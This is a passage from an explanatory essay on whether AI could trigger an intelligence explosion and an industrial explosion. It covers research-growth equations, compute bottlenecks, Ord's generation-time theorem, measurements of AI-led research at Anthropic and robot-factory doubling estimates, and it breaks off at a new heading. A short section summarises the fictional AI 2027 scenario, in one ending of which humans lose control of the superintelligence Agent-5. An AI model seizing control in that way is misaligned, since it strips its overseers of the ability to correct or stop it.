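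Even so, much AI research consists of finding things out. Theory rarely predicts how much a change to a large neural network will help, so developers train models with and without the change and compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. An all-knowing developer could have skipped the experiments and made the same models with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

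### Ideas that get harder to find

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the terms have these meanings:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast it is rising.
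- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate unless more researchers join. (It has nothing to do with the β in Luuk's simulation.)

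With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down as the easy ideas run out. The outcome can change if AI systems do the research, because more efficient systems need less compute and more copies fit on the same chips. If C is the compute that runs these AI researchers, then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Doubling A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes only 87 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, so growth slows and there is no explosion.

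Ord points out that this is a model of a growing workforce, since the AI researchers become cheaper but no cleverer. He thinks it may understate what could happen, because the researchers could also work on their own intelligence.

The equation represents the planner's ignorance through β. Ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first, whereas an all-knowing planner wouldn't have to look for any. But the equation leaves out the need for experiments, which also comes from ignorance. Its only input is labour, so it implies that enough thinking can replace any number of missing experiments.

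### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that a company starts with equal amounts of research labour and experimental compute, and that both matter equally. It then gets far more labour but no more compute for experiments. Under the standard formula, its total research effort grows as follows:

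| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

When σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research continues, in which case a fixed group of humans could produce one too. Research can still accelerate greatly if σ is only slightly below 1, and a 16-fold increase in research effort would transform the field even without further acceleration. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ is greater than β.

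Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and for each they estimated wages, the price of compute, the number of employees and the compute used for research. If companies shift strongly towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, compute is a good substitute for staff.

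When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is therefore about 2.6, which makes compute a very good substitute for labour on this measure.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers may need tests close to the size of their biggest models, and those models keep growing. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.1. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

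The same facts about a hypothetical company can suggest opposite answers about whether compute easily replaces people. Over a few years, the company's compute becomes ten times cheaper, its largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, and wages stay the same. The company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. Measured in raw compute, it is buying more of something that has become cheaper, which suggests that compute easily replaces people. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, so if compute is measured in those experiments, the company is spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

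Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu took from a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, even in response to prices. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate of −0.1 badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that experiments use nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two figures may define research differently.

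The estimate of 2.6 has problems too. Adding the size of the largest training run to the analysis completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. In one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, but close enough that the difference could be chance.

The best additional evidence for a compute bottleneck is that algorithmic progress seems to depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the bottleneck with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A, the quality of the algorithms, or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles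 capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

They also reasonably reply that developers may have found methods that suit large models because those developers expected more compute every year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

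Better use of small experiments could help as well. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. But if AI researchers learned to get the same information from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, they could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. They would first have to check the new method against the old one.

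### How long one loop takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with every improvement taking effect immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design a change, train a model with it and test the result before the next system can benefit. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether an explosion can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability grows without limit as a particular date approaches.

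In a simple example, two AI systems double their capability each time they go around the loop. The first takes a month for every loop. After a year it has doubled 12 times and is about 4,000 times as capable as at the start. The second takes a month for its first loop, half a month for the next, then a quarter, and so on. These times add up to two months, so its capability grows without limit before the two months are over. It completes its twelfth doubling 21 minutes before the end of the two months.

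The system with the month-long loop can't match this even if its gains get much bigger each time. Only a finite number of loops fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord's theorem turns this into a general rule. Capability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, however many loops there are.
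2. The gains from the loops add up to an infinite total.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote no matter how much each loop adds. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a month, the total time is finite, and even tiny, shrinking gains can be enough to produce an asymptote.

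A process without an asymptote can still be fast. A system whose nth loop took 1/n of a month would complete more than 91,000 loops in its first year, while the process with an exponent of 1.01 would take over eight years to reach its asymptote. The theorem is most useful for identifying which assumption an argument needs. Anyone who predicts unlimited growth by a certain date has to explain how generation times could shrink almost to nothing.

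In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff offered one explanation, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and thereby double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so their speed would become infinite after four years. As Ord notes, this assumes that developing new chips takes only thinking. Each generation of chips has needed more researchers and money than the last, and a factory can make a new kind of chip only so quickly.

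Ord expects every loop to have some minimum length. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. An AI system could repeat the short loops very often, but they cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the improvements would probably run out soon. In the longer loops, even a very fast mind has to wait for the training run, unless it trains a smaller model and risks learning less about the large one.

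If generation times reach a minimum, and each loop multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the loops get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loops are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually it levels off at one of the ceilings he lists.

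For example, a system that doubles its capability in each loop might take 12 months for the first loop and 10 per cent less time for each one after that. With no minimum loop time, its capability would approach infinity at exactly ten years. With a minimum of one month, it would reach that minimum after a little over nine years and 24 doublings, then double about ten more times by the ten-year mark, increasing its capability roughly another thousandfold. The minimum prevents infinite growth, but progress is still very fast. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

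### Measuring the loop at AI companies

Even accurate measurements wouldn't show whether growth was heading for an asymptote. Ord shows that a monthly growth rate could rise from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and continue that pattern forever without the process reaching an asymptote. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, which is easier to measure. It occurs when AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

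They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Because ideas get harder to find, total research effort must also double to keep progress at the same percentage rate. Each one-point gain therefore has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

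They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48 per cent, less than the 100 per cent the loop requires.

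Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further from the threshold. But they also think each additional point is becoming more valuable, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

The threshold is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the paper also cites an estimate of a tenfold annual improvement when every stage of development is included. If that estimate is right and research inputs grew as assumed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop is already strong enough. The calculation helps identify which numbers matter, but it can't yet show which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

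Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much of the work AI does. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

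This is a remarkable change for six months, but the share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If those tasks had taken up 26 per cent of a project's time, and Claude did them instantly and nothing else changed, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most other tasks, or lower if people spend much of the time they save checking its work. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

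AI agents can also run out of easy ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1 per cent improvement takes human experts roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, so it may not generalise to other agents or tasks, but it looks like the effect β describes.

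That task had a clear score, but much AI research doesn't, because someone first has to decide what to test and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

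The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In their reviews, other AI systems identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

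Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of resources probably doesn't explain their failures. They stopped too early, when they could have learned more. In Luuk's terms, they were poor choosers of experiments, and a larger budget might not have helped much. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, worked on the study. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving clearly defined scores, agents that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still speed up that progress considerably.

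## Robot factories that double every year

If robots could do every job in a factory, they could build more robots and more factories, which could then build still more. Researchers call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. Each round would take longer than in software, because an AI agent can rerun an experiment within hours, while a planner that wants more power stations, steelworks or machine tools has to build them. Even so, two recent estimates suggest that fully automated industry could double about once a year.

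One estimate is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough research note. The other is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government statistics on what industries buy from each other. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, which is well short of superintelligence.

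In both estimates, the first doublings use existing machines and processes. The planner has to know how to run an entire industrial economy, but it doesn't have to discover anything about nature, so it avoids most of the tests that held up Luuk's simulated researcher.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI could watch and advise them while they work. Then robots take over all physical work, including making robots. A network of factories can together make all the parts, so no single robot has to copy itself. Eventually very small machines, or nanotechnology, take over, because small objects are quicker to build than large ones.

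Davidson and Hadshar think that in the last stage robots might double in days or weeks, because in good conditions fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They treat this as a limit, but these animals only show that such speeds are possible, and machines might double faster.

They expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
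- Better organisation triples output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The manual workforce doubles, as office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into factories.

These multiply to 12, which they round to ten.

This stage includes a plausible way to collect local knowledge. An AI that watched through thousands of phones would soon learn that a certain press jams in humid weather, even if nobody had written it down. But Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how long this would take, or how many of the AI's suggested changes would fail. They also assume that most of what makes the best firms good would work elsewhere.

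Binder is much more cautious about that. The third part of his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that a US manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could supply, such as better management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. That implies a gain of a little over 10 per cent, where Davidson and Hadshar assume 200 per cent. They look at firms further above the average, but this explains only part of the difference.

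### Two routes to a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories could double by comparing the value of factories with the value of what they produce each year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new factories and machines a year can make another like it in a year. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years.

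Forethought prints both amounts in billions, which can't be right. Manufacturers added $2.68 trillion of value in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* shows that private nonresidential capital in the United States was already worth $127 billion in 1925, so manufacturers can't have had only $5.4 billion of capital in 2022. The error doesn't affect the ratio. Forethought's summary table also inverts the formula, but the text correctly divides capital by yearly output.

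Two years is a little too long for factories that reinvest continuously, because a plant that opens in January can help build one that opens in June. With compounding, the same figures give a doubling time of about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar also consider that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that human labour makes up about half the cost of new capital, but that robots can work day and night. They expect these factors to roughly cancel out.

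They then divide the two years by a factor of two to four, because superhumanly capable AI would run the factories better, and arrive at a year or less. They get this factor by reducing the sixfold gain from better workers and better firms in the first stage, since new factories are hard to build quickly. Their shorter estimate therefore depends on how much more the AI knows than people do about running a factory.

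Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive as the average worker would produce $240,000 worth of labour a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that cost is for robots built in an existing factory. When robots must also build the factories quickly, the cost goes up a lot, and Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost. They give this route less weight. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years", so the figure isn't very precise.

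### Learning curves and later acceleration

Manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the robot population grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data for robots, so they use estimates from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
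| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without raw data) | 1 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is the kind of vertical asymptote that Ord analyses. Physical limits would prevent this, but in Davidson and Hadshar's middle calculation the doubling time falls to a few hours before the robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They warn that a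 type of machine with a poor learning curve and no substitute could slow everything else.

On a learning curve, costs fall with experience, partly because engineers discover faults and better methods that they hadn't foreseen. An all-knowing planner would already know these and would make cheap robots from the first day, so its robot production would grow faster at first but wouldn't accelerate in this way. The acceleration in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate comes from a planner that starts out ignorant and learns by producing.

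### An economy as a set of recipes

Binder begins with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each table gives something like a recipe for every industry. The recipe for cars, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of inputs such as steel, glass and electricity go into a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs. The US government surveys businesses every five years and takes years to compile the results, so Binder's tables, which cover 402 industries, describe production methods from 2017.

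New factories are of little use today without people to staff them. If robots replace the workers, the economy can make everything it needs to grow. Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, gets a similar economy by setting wages to zero in Leontief's model, and notes that it has a maximum rate of growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out his model as two tables, one for the goods each activity consumes and one for the goods it produces.

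An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. It has 100 identical machines and no workers. In a year, a machine can either make three tonnes of steel or use three tonnes to build another machine.

If 50 of the 100 machines make steel, they produce 150 tonnes a year, exactly what the other 50 need to build 50 new machines. The economy then grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. This is von Neumann's maximum growth rate for this economy, and only the even split achieves it. With 80 machines making steel, only 20 can build machines, and most of the steel piles up. With 20 making steel, there is enough for only 20 new machines, and 60 of the 80 building machines are idle.

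For hundreds of industries, Binder solves the same problem with matrices:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. The term Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces equipment that wears out, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with nothing left over.

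He finds that a fully automated economy using American methods could double in about a year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation for 398 industries and adds further costs one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Assumption added at each step | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run day and night |
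|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes a month to start working, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even with construction delays, the doubling time stays well under two years as long as the economy reinvests everything. By Binder's technical figures, if plants run as they do now, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and the computing they need lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. These figures don't really support his article's claim that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without much effect on growth.

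### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix.

In the two-industry economy, this slows the start. Suppose that each machine can do only one job, and that 90 of the 100 make steel. The other ten build ten more builders in the first year, and the number of builders then doubles every year. Over four years the total number of machines goes from 100 to 110, 130, 170 and 250. The first doubling takes more than three years instead of 1.7, even though nobody has made a mistake. After three years the mix is almost even, and growth is close to its maximum.

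Binder does this calculation with 71 industries in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In his model, an ideal planner decides at every moment what each industry makes and where to invest, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double if plants run as they do now, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. Running plants day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it back to about four years. Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

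Even the ideal planner, which knows every recipe exactly and never misjudges demand, needs several years for the first doubling because it begins with too few machine-tool factories. A planner with bounded knowledge would face the same shortage and would also have to learn how to run the factories it had.

### What the tables leave out

A recipe in dollars contains very little know-how. It might show what a chip factory spends on chemicals, but not how to adjust the equipment so that the chips work. Binder's definition of AGI covers this gap, since a system that can do any human job can presumably learn one. New employees learn jobs from manuals, colleagues and their own mistakes. In the early years of automation, human workers would still be there to answer questions, so the planner wouldn't have to rediscover everything they know.

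A superintelligence would get less help with methods that nobody uses any more. In the third part of the series, the planner can mix recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Older factories used more workers and less machinery, which is an advantage if robots make labour cheap. Binder combines this with other changes, such as removing offices and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. But a table of what steel mills bought in 1947 doesn't show how to run one, and most of the people who knew are dead. A good engineer could work out much of it again, though probably with some failed batches. According to the series, Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of capital could become, and no measurements support those figures.

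The planner also has to keep the industries in balance, which may be easier than it sounds. Suppose the planner of the two-industry economy thinks that a new machine needs three tonnes of steel, when waste brings the true figure to four. The planner would then split the machines evenly between the industries and get about 37 new ones a year, compared with almost 43 for the best split. The error reduces growth by an eighth, and the planner would notice it within weeks because builders would be waiting for steel. Real input-output tables can also stay accurate for years. According to Binder, Leontief used his in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points.

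Prices currently do much of this balancing. A listener commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, thought a superintelligence could manage the calculation without prices but might struggle to get the information they now reveal, such as how much someone would have to earn to dig a trench. The listener made an exception for a single unified system, whose parts would report what they needed. Factories that mostly build one another come close to that exception, at least until they need land or ore that someone else owns.

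In Binder's account of the boom, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the economy doesn't need a central planner. But his timetable for the first doubling is based on the ideal planner, and real investors would sometimes build the wrong factories and lose time.

### Weak links, chips and copper

Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation, expects much slower change. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that faster automation will raise output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. The tasks that people still do are "weak links" that hold back the rest. They say the weakest part of the estimate is the speed of automation, for which they relied on ChatGPT.

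Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than people think. If humans still have to do one task in 20, the workers who did the other 19 can switch to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This assumes that newcomers can learn the task quickly, but former lorry drivers, for example, would need several years to learn to align the optics in chip-making machines.

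Another difference between the forecasts is that Jones and Tonetti try to predict how automation will spread, while Binder calculates what would happen once it was complete. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) likewise thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder partly agrees, writing in his technical series that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

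Chipmaking may be the hardest industry to expand quickly. In the LessWrong discussion of Binder's first part, titled *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a commenter argued that advanced chip production could be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. The industry is very complex and has long lead times, which more money might not shorten. Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that the economy could order more of them earlier. He added that he hadn't studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger category in his data. His answer works for a shortage of money or materials, but less well if nobody knows how to get a new factory to produce good chips sooner.

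Raw materials seem to be a smaller problem, except for oil. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder thinks even large increases in its cost would do little harm. In the first part of his series, he estimates that the world has used about half of its recoverable oil and that the rest couldn't supply an economy five times as large. At projected 2030 costs, running everything on nuclear power, or on solar power with four hours of batteries, would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to roughly 1.4 or 1.5. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

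A tenfold larger economy would need at least another 4.2 billion tonnes of copper, twice as much as geologists have identified. The estimate of total resources, 5 to 6 billion tonnes, includes undiscovered deposits. An all-knowing planner could start digging in the right places, but a real one would have to survey and drill first. It could also make this missing knowledge less important by using aluminium, which is plentiful and replaces copper in most electrical equipment, although the motors and transformers are somewhat larger.

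### Delays that happen once and delays that repeat

Binder also responds to those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. He argues that a few years of slow adoption would postpone the explosion without stopping it, and that such a delay is minor given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is true of a one-time delay, but a delay that affects every new factory is much more serious, as a simple growth model shows.

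The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that working plant produces a times its own value in new plant each year, and that new plant starts working after a lag of L years. The economy's growth rate g then solves this equation:

g = a × e^(−gL)

The lag L slows growth because a plant that starts up today was ordered when the economy was smaller. The third part of Binder's series uses a one-industry model like this to explain construction delays, but L can also include the time a planner spends finding out why a finished plant doesn't work properly. With no lag, the economy doubles every year if a is 0.693.

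| Lag for every new plant | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 85-fold |
| 2 years | 2 years | 32-fold |

A two-year lag halves the growth rate because the economy was half its present size when it paid for the plants now starting up. The illustration assumes that extra capital never brings diminishing returns, however large the economy gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts that rely on this assumption. If good sites ran out, growth would slow with or without a lag.

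Suppose the planner spends two years learning to run a robot steelworks, and every later plant works immediately. The economy is 256 times its original size after ten years and 1,024 times after 12. It stays two years behind an economy that never had a delay. If each plant instead takes two years to start working, the economy needs 20 years to grow 1,024-fold, and it falls further behind with every doubling. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, the one-off delay shifts the line to the right and the repeated delay makes it less steep.

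The kind of delay a planner faces depends on what it doesn't know. A missing general fact, such as the temperature at which a furnace lining cracks, delays the economy only once, because every later steelworks can use the result. Local knowledge is harder to reuse, because each new site has its own soil, water and electricity faults that somebody has to investigate. The planner can investigate a thousand sites at once, but each new plant still has to wait for its own results.

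Experience should shorten the delay, though. If start-up takes two years for the first generation of plants, one year for the next, then six months and so on, the delays add up to less than four years, so they do no more lasting damage than a single long delay. Binder's model includes some start-up time for 19 industries, such as metals, chemicals and chips, and assumes that AI would cut it to about a third. It assumes that plants in the other industries work at full capacity as soon as they're built, which is generous given how real factories have started up.

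The lag also limits what better management can achieve. Running every plant four times as productively would cut the doubling time from a year to three months if there were no lag, but only from two years to one with a two-year lag. The two- to fourfold boost that Davidson and Hadshar credit to AI would therefore speed up growth much less if the AI couldn't also get new plants working sooner.

A lag would also limit their later acceleration. If robots became a thousand times easier to make, the doubling time in the illustration would fall from a year to about nine hours without any lag, but only to about 29 days with a constant six-month lag. A planner that capable would presumably shorten the lag too, but it would have to do so in every industry the robots depended on.

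Cheaper robots also usually require new designs, which can have new faults. A planner that keeps to one design can fix the faults once and then copy the corrected design, much as Binder's economy copies the methods of 2017. If the planner keeps redesigning its plants, it may have to find new faults in every generation. In the illustration, if a redesign made plants four times as productive but added two years to every start-up, the economy would still double once a year.

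## Starting up a factory: wartime bombers, car plants and AI 2027

Most estimates of how fast robot factories could multiply assume that a finished plant soon works properly. Real factories have often needed months or years to reach full output. AI 2027, one of the best-known takeoff scenarios, allows robot factories much less time and cites Second World War factories as its precedent.

### A robot economy in under a year

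*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional history of the next few years in which an American company, OpenBrain, builds a superintelligence. In one of its two endings, humans lose control of the AI, Agent-5. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI acts as the central planner and governments waive the usual red tape. Displaced workers come to build the factories, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. On its own, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and it grows faster than that while it can still trade with the human economy.

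In the other ending, people keep control of a safer AI, and OpenBrain starts buying car factories in early 2028. American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company expects to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids.

Judged by weight, one robot per car is a cautious assumption, since a car weighs well over a tonne and most humanoid robots weigh less than a tenth of that. But a car plant consists largely of presses, welding lines and paint shops, while robots need motors, gearboxes and sensors, which other factories would have to supply.

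Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that factories would be converted about five times as fast as when car makers switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess and don't derive it. They expect a speedup because superintelligences would run the whole process. An AI could be on a video call with every worker, explaining which piece to install where, and on the phone to every supplier at the same time. They also mention that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, but they discount this claim heavily.

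For the doubling time, Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and they think the plant itself weighs well under a million. This comparison leaves out the factories that make the parts and the mills that make the steel. If the assembly plant weighed a million tons and its suppliers another five million, the whole system would need four years to produce its own weight. Its output would also be cars, which are much easier to make, ton for ton, than machine tools. Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly agree with Forethought's account of the industrial explosion, so the two estimates of about a year aren't independent.

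AI 2027 does not assume an all-knowing planner. In one of the scenario's two endings, Agent-5 has read every book on every subject, but according to a note this "doesn't make it omniscient". It has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, and some people briefly remain better at niche skills. In the other ending, the AI designs robots at superhuman speed but still needs to experiment in the real world, though substantially less than human experts would. Good simulations replace some of the tests, and a lot of data comes from companies that had already built large fleets of robots by 2027.

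Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the estimate also assumes full superintelligences starting work in a normal human world. In a slower transition, each generation of AI would inherit factories that the previous one had already measured and improved. Agent-5 inherits no such factories, so it has to do most of its learning during the months of conversion.

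The group as a whole has a somewhat later median date for AGI than the scenario does, because the scenario depicts something closer to the course they consider most likely. A later start would give people more time to build robots and collect data first, but it wouldn't change how long a new production line takes to get going.

### Three years to build a bomber an hour

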